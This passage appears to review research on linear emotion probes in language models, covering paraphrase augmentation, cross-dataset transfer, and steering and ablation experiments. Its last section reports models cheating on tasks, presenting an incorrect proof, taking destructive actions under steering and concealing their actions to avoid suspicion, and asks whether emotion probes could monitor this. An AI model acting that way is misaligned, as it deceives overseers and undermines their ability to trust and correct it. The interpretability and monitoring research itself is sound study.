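These results suggest that adding emotion changes the activations more than ordinary rewording does, though the emotional versions may also have added more new words than the paraphrases did. The results do not show that a probe would still label a text "fear" after it was paraphrased, because the labels for this probe were kinds of rewriting, not emotions.

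*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reworded the instruction but not the stories. It measured how a story's activations change when the prompt asks about the story's emotion instead of its topic, and fitted transformations that reproduce this change. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the transformations fitted three rewordings of the emotion question about as well as the original, except in the earliest layers. This helps with choosing a prompt, but it doesn't show whether rewording a story would change a probe's output.

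### The limit of augmentation

Paraphrases are cheap, so it is tempting to make a large training set from a few source texts. A short derivation shows why the benefit runs out. Take the projection of each text onto some direction, and suppose that version j of source i has the value

xᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + wᵢⱼ

Here μ is the true average for the emotion, sᵢ is the effect of the situation, with variance S, and wᵢⱼ is the effect of the wording, with variance W. All these effects are independent. With m sources and k versions of each, the class average contains the average of m situation effects and the average of mk wording effects. Its variance is

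S/m + W/(mk)

More paraphrases reduce only the second term. With S = W = 1 and 50 texts in total:

| Sources | Versions of each | Variance of the class average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 + 1/50 = 1.02 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/5 + 1/50 = 0.22 |
| 50 | 1 | 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 |

A single text has a variance of S + W = 2, so 50 versions of one source are equivalent to about two independent texts. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only two. Paraphrases help more if wording matters more than the situation. With W = 9 and S = 1, 50 versions of one source are equivalent to about 8.5 independent texts.

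The formula can also help with a budget. Suppose that c is the cost of a new situation divided by the cost of a new wording. For a fixed total cost, the variance is lowest with

k = √(c × W/S)

versions per source. If a new situation costs 16 times as much as a new wording and S = W, four versions per source are best, and the rest of the money should go into more sources.

The effects are not always independent. If one generator writes all the paraphrases, its style does not average out. A difference-of-means direction is not affected by a style that shifts all emotions equally, or by topics that all emotions share. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore lost less than the formula suggests by using 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The 12 stories were also newly written, not paraphrases of each other.

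### Nine stories with fifty paraphrases each

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, built a valence axis from nine short stories, one for each emotion class, including "neutral". None of the stories names its emotion. The fear story, for example, describes footsteps quickening behind someone walking home alone at night.

Radwan and colleagues had a Qwen model write 50 paraphrases of each story, instructing it to preserve all emotional content but use different words and sentence structures. They kept paraphrases of 5 to 80 tokens that were far enough from the original in an embedding space. These filters remove paraphrases too similar to the original, but they can't detect one whose emotion has changed. The researchers averaged the last-token activations at the penultimate layer of Qwen3-4B for each of the nine classes. The first principal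 component of these averages was the valence axis.

They tested the axis on SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, without fitting anything to its labels. The AUROC was 0.832. An appendix gives the result for different numbers of paraphrases:

| Paraphrases per story | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on SST-2 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.837 |

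(The appendix table gives 0.837 for 50 paraphrases, while the text gives 0.832.)

The curve fits the derivation. At 15 paraphrases, the wording term has fallen to a fifteenth of its original size, and adding more paraphrases gains almost nothing. The dip at five is within the reported variation between runs. At 50, that variation is 0.000, probably because every run used the same 50 paraphrases. It therefore does not measure how much the result would vary with nine other stories.

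An AUROC above 0.8 with only one story per emotion is consistent with the formula, because valence is a contrast between groups of emotions. Four of the stories are unpleasant (anger, disgust, fear and sadness) and four are pleasant (amusement, inspiration, joy and tenderness), so the quirks of single stories partly average out, and m is closer to four than to one. A direction for fear alone would not benefit from this averaging and would partly represent details of the fear story, such as footsteps and dark streets.

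Radwan and colleagues also tested five alternative sets of prompts and report an average correlation above 0.93 between the resulting axes' scores for descriptions of 28 videos. The appendix describes this check as "story rephrasing", so the situations in the stories may have stayed the same. If the situations were new, the result is good evidence that the choice of stories matters little for valence.

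In another control, they replaced all the content words with invented ones and kept the grammar. The AUROC fell to 0.52, so sentence structure alone is not enough for the probe to work. But this result doesn't show whether the probe detects the emotion or just words such as "sour" or "died".

The claim that the axis does as well as a trained classifier is doubtful. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.837 for a logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled sentences, but elsewhere reports 0.951 for the same number. By the second set of figures, the axis is only about as good as a classifier trained on 80 to 100 sentences, which is still impressive for nine stories.

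Many directions besides this axis also carry sentiment. A probe using all the dimensions had an AUROC of 0.909. When Radwan and colleagues removed the valence axis from the activations and retrained the probe, its AUROC was 0.907. This drop was larger than the drop from removing random directions, but the activations still held almost all the information the probe needed. A method can therefore find a valid direction for valence and still miss most of the information about valence in the activations.

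A follow-up, *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026), replaced the paraphrases with about 50 freely written passages per emotion. By the formula, this should give much more precise class averages, but the AUROC on SST-2 fell to 0.772 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.787 in Qwen3-8B.

This doesn't refute the formula, because the models and layers were different. The layer mattered a lot, as the same method scored at chance halfway through Qwen3-8B. A more precise average also doesn't guarantee that the main axis of variation will match sentiment in film reviews. A fair comparison of the two designs would require building both axes at the same layer of the same model, from the same number of texts.

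Radwan also found that the method needed about 20 passages per emotion to work noticeably better than chance, while the earlier axis reached 0.740 with one text per emotion. Using only the nine emotion words gave 0.50. A number of texts that is enough for one model may therefore be far too small for another.

### Keeping the words and changing the emotion

A probe that labels every text "anger" gives the same label to every paraphrase and has no accuracy gap, so a probe's label must also change when the emotion does. The reverse test checks this by keeping the wording almost the same and changing a detail that alters the emotional meaning.

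Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the number in a prompt. One of their templates was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranged from safe to dangerous doses. They measured the emotion directions at the colon after "Assistant", and the activations changed with the dose. They conclude that the directions follow the meaning of the message rather than its words or numerical patterns.

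Emotion words cannot explain this result, but a numerical explanation is harder to rule out. A direction that simply responds to large numbers would also become more active as the dose rises. Templates in which the number has a different effect can rule this out:

- "I took {X} mg of tylenol": fear should rise with the number.
- "I'm lost in the woods and my phone has {X}% battery": fear should fall with the number.
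- "My raffle ticket is number {X}": fear should stay about the same.

Reading the probe at the colon also limits the conclusion, because a change there could mean that the model is preparing an alarmed answer. To test a probe for the emotion in the message, a researcher should read a message token after the number, such as the full stop, because activations before the number cannot differ. Using numbers with the same token count keeps the positions comparable.

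The results of the two tests can be compared on the same scale. Suppose a probe's fear score rises by 1.2 when the dose in a message goes from safe to dangerous, and scores for paraphrases of the same message have a standard deviation of 0.4. The change in meaning then has three times the effect of a typical change in wording. If the standard deviation were 1.5, the change to a dangerous dose would affect the score less than ordinary rewording does, even if the score still rose with the dose on average.

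A researcher who adds such templates to the training data should keep all the numbers for a template together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can learn that 8,000 goes with fear in the Tylenol sentence, and it will then classify 7,000 correctly without using any information about what the dose means.

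## Testing on new material and by changing the activations

A paraphrase keeps the topic of the original text and usually its genre, since a reworded film review is still a film review. To find out whether a probe depends on topic or genre, researchers have to apply it, without retraining it, to texts on other topics and in other genres.

Genre can affect a probe's scores even when both classes come from the same genre. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contribute to a sentiment probe's score on film reviews. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on positive and negative texts, so it seems to mark genre. Such a feature adds roughly the same amount to every review's score, so it can't help separate positive reviews from negative ones. But the cut-off has to allow for that amount, and may therefore be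 wrong for texts that lack the feature.

### Topics, datasets, languages and conversation

Changing only the topic at first helps because a failure then has fewer possible causes. With AIPsy-Affect, a researcher can train on the vignettes from five of the six domains, test on the sixth, and repeat this for each domain. A probe that scores 80% with the domains mixed and 55% on held-out domains depends on familiar topics for much of its accuracy. The test requires every emotion to appear in every topic. If all the texts about births are joyful, holding out births also changes the share of joyful texts in the training data.

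A stricter test uses training data in which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether a probe for grammatical sentences merely detected probable ones. They trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule. Across 25 models, average accuracy never fell by more than 3.19 percentage points. For emotion, one could train the probe on joyful texts about hospitals and sad texts about birthdays, then test it on ordinary texts.

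Testing a probe on another dataset usually changes the author, genre and labelling method at once, which makes a drop in accuracy harder to explain but a good score more convincing.

Testing a probe in a new language removes most of the words that the test sentences share with the training sentences. Li and Kim fitted probes on English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin in five models. The share of successful tests fell only slightly in the two Llama models but sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so transfer in one model is weak evidence of transfer in another. Transfer across languages is strong evidence that a probe isn't just responding to particular words, but it could still be responding to topic. If a model represents "funeral" and its Mandarin translation similarly, a probe that links funerals with sadness will work in both languages.

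The test on natural conversation comes last because nearly everything changes, including how common each emotion is. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are angry, and a probe flags 800 of them along with 5% of the rest. That makes 4,950 false alarms, so only 14% of the flagged messages are angry. In a test set with equal numbers of angry and other texts, 94% of those flagged by the same probe would be angry.

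Sofroniew and colleagues looked up the highest-scoring passages in documents that included real chat transcripts. Those passages alone aren't enough to find the emotional messages a direction misses, so people also have to label a random sample of messages.

### Cut-offs and label sets on new data

Suppose a probe's anger scores average 2 for angry texts and 0 for others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the cut-off is 1. The probe labels 84% of each group correctly. In a new dataset, every score is 1.5 higher because of the genre. The probe now labels 99% of the angry texts correctly but only 31% of the others. Its AUROC is 0.92 on both datasets because the ranking hasn't changed.

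Researchers should therefore report the AUROC alongside the accuracy with the original cut-off. They can also adjust the probe to the new data, but what a good score shows then depends on how much they adjusted:

| What the researcher takes from the new data | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The direction and the cut-off both transfer |
| The average score of unlabelled texts | The direction transfers, if the classes are about as common as before |
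| Labelled texts, to set a new cut-off | The direction transfers, if the score comes from other texts |
| Labelled texts, to refit the weights | The emotion is decodable there, which says nothing about transfer |

Subtracting the new average can make the probe mislabel texts when the proportion in each class changes. In the example, suppose half the training texts were angry but only 10% of the new ones are. After centring, the non-angry texts lie only 0.2 below the cut-off on average, and the probe labels 42% of them angry.

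Scoring matched pairs requires no cut-off. Li and Kim also counted how often the grammatical sentence of a pair scored higher than the ungrammatical one. These figures are not comparable with ordinary accuracy. The probe in the example classifies 84% of single texts correctly but ranks 92% of random pairs correctly.

If the new dataset uses different emotion labels, the researcher should write down how the old labels map to the new ones before seeing any predictions. When several old labels map to one new label, the researcher should add their probabilities. Suppose a probe gives a text 0.4 for "sad", 0.3 for "afraid" and 0.3 for "terrified", and the new dataset has only "sadness" and "fear". The most probable old label is "sad", but after adding, the prediction is "fear", with a probability of 0.6. Texts whose labels have no counterpart have to be left out, and the paper should report how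 many there were. The researcher then needs to rescore the original test set with the reduced labels, so that both scores have the same chance level.

### What Reichman and colleagues refitted

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) make the broadest comparison across datasets. They conclude that emotion representations generalise across eight human-written datasets in five languages, though the list has five languages besides English (Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French). The texts range from Reddit comments and news headlines to German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

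Reichman and colleagues started from a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. They ran it through five models from the Llama, OLMo and Ministral families, averaged the activations over tokens, and found the main directions of variation. They then asked how well the human-written datasets matched this emotion space, partly by fitting an alignment map:

W* = argmin ‖YW − X‖²

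Here X holds activations for synthetic texts, and Y holds activations for human-written texts with the same emotion labels, so the map W is fitted on the new dataset using its labels. In the full 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, W could match up to 4,096 pairs exactly, whatever the texts were about, so a small error does not show that anything transferred.

The paper is inconsistent about whether a new probe was trained for each dataset. Its description of the data says that the probes use only human-written datasets, which suggests a new probe for each one, but its conclusion refers to probes that were trained in one domain and generalise to others. Separate probes are more likely, because the paper gives one accuracy per dataset and no table showing results for each pair of training and test datasets. If so, the accuracies show that emotion can be decoded in many kinds of text, but not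 whether any single probe works on all of them.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| English tweets (CARER) | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| English headlines | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| English tweets (EmoEvent) | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Spanish tweets (EmoEvent) | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Hindi stories | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| German plays | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Italian comments | 0.46 | 0.57 |
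| French texts for children | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The two values of 0.11 also occur in both OLMo models and in Ministral. They are about one in nine, which would be chance level with nine labels, and the paper's steering experiment uses nine. The base Llama model scored 0.55 and 0.50 on the same tweets, so an error in processing the labels is more likely than missing information. Excluding EmoEvent raises the Instruct model's average from 0.40 to 0.50 for English and from 0.45 to 0.54 for the other languages. The paper doesn't report the chance level or the share of the most common label, so a score like 0.29 on the German plays is hard to judge.

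Another of their comparisons needs no fitting and is better evidence for transfer. For the same emotion, the average vectors of the synthetic and human-written texts had mean cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94. Whether these values are high depends on how similar the vectors for different emotions are. Different emotions can look just as similar if the average they share has not been subtracted. In the data of Bollepally and colleagues, the similarity between different emotions exceeded 0.99 for this reason.

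As a control, Reichman and colleagues compared the synthetic emotion texts with maths problems. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average distortion of distances was 29.06, where the ideal is 1. But they left four emotion datasets out of that comparison because those datasets also had very high distortion in many layers. They also measured stress-2, where lower is better. The maths problems scored 0.28, the German plays 0.29 and the headlines 0.36. Stress-2 can't show that the fit is due to emotion, because the headlines, which are labelled for emotion, fit worse than the maths problems.

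### Does transfer depend on shared words?

Research on emotion probes lacks a table showing the accuracy of every probe on every dataset without refitting. Li and Kim made one for grammar, using 40 datasets that each contain one kind of grammatical contrast, such as subject-verb agreement. They fitted a difference-of-means direction on each dataset and tested it on all 40, which gave 1,600 accuracies for each model and token position.

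They then measured how similar each pair of datasets was: the share of unique words in common, the difference in sentence length, and the cosine similarity of the activations. A regression related these to accuracy:

accuracy = a + b₁ · length difference + b₂ · word overlap + b₃ · activation similarity + model effect

All three had significant effects, so part of the apparent transfer was associated with surface similarity. After Li and Kim removed the estimated effects, the accuracies were still well above those with shuffled labels, so shared words alone can't explain the transfer.

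The same analysis for emotion would take four steps:

1. Choose about eight datasets with a common label set, fit a probe on each, and apply it unchanged to the other seven. This gives 56 transfer scores.
2. For each pair of datasets, measure the overlap in vocabulary, ignoring words like "the", and the difference in length.
3. Train a lexical baseline on the first dataset of each pair and test it on the second. Plain overlap counts "table" as much as "furious", while this score counts shared words only as far as they predict the label.
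4. Relate the probe's transfer scores to these measures, and look closely at pairs where the lexical baseline is at chance.

The regression could distinguish cases that a single transfer score could not. Suppose one fitted line is AUROC = 0.68 + 0.5 × overlap and another is AUROC = 0.50 + 1.1 × overlap. Both predict 0.83 at 30% overlap, but with no shared words the first predicts 0.68 and the second predicts 0.50, which is chance. If no pair has an overlap below 20%, though, the prediction for zero overlap is an extrapolation and may be wrong.

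Each dataset contributes to 14 of the 56 scores, so the scores are not independent, and confidence intervals should come from resampling whole datasets. I would also leave activation similarity out of the main regression. Two datasets can have similar activations because they convey the same emotions, and adjusting for this similarity would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

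Li and Kim also removed competing properties, such as a sentence's plausibility, from the probe's direction, much as Sofroniew and colleagues removed the components they found in neutral text. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed directions for properties other than grammar, but fell to chance when they removed the average of directions from other grammar datasets, which confirms that the method can remove a signal. An emotion researcher could likewise remove a direction for text length or for illness as a topic.

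### Adding and removing a direction

A probe that transfers everywhere could still depend on information that the model never uses. To test for use, researchers change the activations while the model runs and observe its output. Steering adds a multiple of the unit vector v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes the variation along v. If c is the average of v·h over many texts, one version is

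h′ = h − (v·h − c)v

This sets every text's value along v to the average. Setting it to zero instead could push the activations far from those the model normally produces.

Steering along v can change the output even if the model's activations rarely vary in that direction without intervention, because a large change may disturb other computations. Ablating v can have no effect on a model that does use it, because other directions may carry the same information. Radwan and colleagues found such redundancy when they removed their valence axis and a retrained probe did almost as well as before. Later layers can also restore the information. Both interventions need a control that makes changes of the same size in random directions, like the one Khan and colleagues used for sentiment.

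### The preference experiment on Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion directions influence which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They wrote a list of 64 activities and had the model choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They then turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

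They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured activation along the emotion directions on the words describing the activity. Across activities, activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with the Elo score at r = 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction at r = −0.74.

To test steering, they split the activities into two groups of 32, added an emotion direction to the model's activations on the words of one group, and left the other group unchanged. They repeated this with 35 directions. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated rival from 50% to 77% and 15%, respectively. Across the 35 directions, correlation with preference was itself correlated with the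 steering effect (r = 0.85).

This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior and are not just readable from its activations, because the researchers measured and steered with the same vectors. It is weaker evidence for 35 separate emotional influences, because the directions vary strongly along a common valence axis. That axis alone could produce much of the 0.85 by making activities more or less attractive.

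The steering vector was also large, at half the average length of the activations in each steered layer. In the Llama model that Bollepally and colleagues probed, a cosine similarity above 0.99 means that the average activations for two emotions differ by at most about 14% of their length, if their lengths are similar. Claude may differ, but the steering was probably much larger than the variation between ordinary texts. It may also have changed the activity's apparent meaning. Adding "hostile" to the words "format data into tables" could make the task read as hostile, which would lower its score without any change in how the model weighs emotions.

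### Where probing and steering disagree

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* found that a probe could tell anger, happiness and surprise apart in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at once, even though the steering directions for the three emotions were nearly the same. On unfamiliar speakers, the probe's accuracy was 0.661 at layer 8 and 0.678 at layer 24, compared with 0.333 for chance.

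Each steering direction was the average activation for an emotion minus the average for neutral speech. To see how distinct the directions were, the study computed them separately from two halves of the speakers. At layer 24, the anger direction had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with anger from the other half and 0.60 with surprise. Happiness had a similarity of 0.60 with happiness from the other half and 0.59 with surprise. Only sadness was clearly distinct, as its similarity with sadness from the other half was 0.58 higher than with the closest other emotion.

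The effects on Moshi's speech matched these similarities. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the recordings:

| Direction added | Score for that emotion | Highest score for another emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.18 | Happy, 0.33 |
| Happy | 0.48 | Surprised, 0.28 |
| Sad | 0.65 | Happy, 0.04 |
| Surprised | 0.14 | Happy, 0.46 |

Random directions of the same size hardly changed the scores. Removing half of the component that the emotion directions share raised the angry score from 0.18 to 0.29 and roughly halved the happy score. Removing all of it reduced the angry score to 0.02, so the shared component also helped make the speech sound angry.

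The study shows that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that a difference-of-means direction from the same data will steer towards the right emotion. It doesn't show that Moshi doesn't use what the probe detects, because nobody steered with the probe's own direction. The probe was a logistic regression, which can give weight to small differences between emotions, while the steering used differences of means, which a large shared component can dominate. Part of the failure for anger also came from producing the sound, because the angry score fell to 40% of its original value when Moshi reproduced real recordings.

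A more flexible intervention can succeed where a single direction fails. Reichman and colleagues trained a small neural network for each emotion to shift activations within their emotion space. This raised the share of English texts that Llama 3.1 8B labelled with the target emotion from 9% to 83%. In a test on three emotions, removing the networks' non-linear step cut the success rate from 99.7% to 25.9% for sadness and from 32.7% to 1.3% for fear. The networks were trained to make the model output the emotion word, so their success shows that these activations can control the answer, but doesn't show that the activations control it when the model runs normally.

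*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* approached the question by looking for the parts of a computation that affect only the probe. It replaced the feed-forward units of two small models with many sparse features, each active on few inputs. For each prompt, it traced which features fed the probe's score and which fed the score of the next token, then removed them in groups. For a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, which had an average score of 102.5, the results were:

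| Features removed | Change in probe score | Prompts where the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| Those feeding only the probe | −61.2 | 0% |
| Those feeding only the next token | +/−0.7 at most | 100% |
| Those feeding both | −66.0 | 38% |

More than half of the probe's score therefore came from features whose removal left the next token unchanged. The separation was less clean for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of prompts.

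The design partly guarantees this result, since features that feed only the probe are defined as those that the tracing did not link to the next token. The shared features affected both the probe's score and the next token. One token is also a narrow measure of output. Near the end of a film review, the next word may be "the" whether the review is good or bad, and the sentiment may affect only the verdict two sentences later. A probe's score can change a lot without any immediate change in behaviour, but showing that the model doesn't use the information at all would require testing longer outputs.

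### What human emotion categories may miss

All of these experiments start from emotions that people have named. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that this limits what Sofroniew and colleagues' directions can reveal. Claude may represent situations by features such as how few options remain, how likely someone is to be watching, or whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so the emotion directions would capture part of this structure, but they would miss anything orthogonal to all 171 of them.

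Peiris bases the argument on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on a later model's behaviour and safety tests. Three results matter most:

- When the model kept failing at a task, the "desperate" direction became more active, then fell once the model had found a shortcut, even a dishonest one. Peiris reads this as a change from having no way forward to having one. In one case, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose while the model presented an incorrect proof.
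- Steering with positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering with negative ones reduced them. A direction for perfectionism, which is a personality trait, worked like the negative emotions. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a cautious context.
- When the model concealed what it had done, the system card reports features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but no emotion scores. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions without being given emotion labels.

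Peiris also points to an earlier result from Sofroniew and colleagues. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it cheat more on tasks, but its text didn't sound desperate. Steering it away from "calm" also made it cheat more, and its text sounded agitated. Peiris argues that if desperation had caused the cheating, the text should have sounded desperate in the first case.

The best reply is that much of this evidence fits both views. Satisfaction with a wrong proof is odd only if the direction is supposed to indicate whether the proof is right, and people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. A state can also change a decision without changing the tone. Two unpleasant emotions can have opposite effects, as when fear makes someone careful and desperation makes them reckless. Peiris objects that assigning a different emotion to each behaviour makes the theory hard to refute, but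 it is just as easy to name a suitable situation after the fact.

The two views also differ less than they seem to, because Sofroniew and colleagues define an emotion concept broadly enough to include the situations that evoke it. Having few options left under pressure is therefore part of what they mean by "desperate". Their steering results are evidence that the direction influences behaviour, whether it is named for the emotion or the situation. They do not claim that emotion directions have a special status or cover everything the model represents.

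This reply defends the causal claim but concedes the blind spot, which matters more to someone who wants to use emotion probes to monitor a model. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the concealment episodes. If their readings stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, a monitor that relied on emotion probes alone would have missed the behaviour.

The angle between the directions is a less reliable guide. The ten nearest emotion directions had cosine similarities of about 0.13 with a feature that marks risky code, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, though all 171 together could account for more. Even a feature at right angles to every emotion direction might usually occur together with fear, and an emotion probe would then still respond. Running the probes on the episodes would show whether they respond in those cases.
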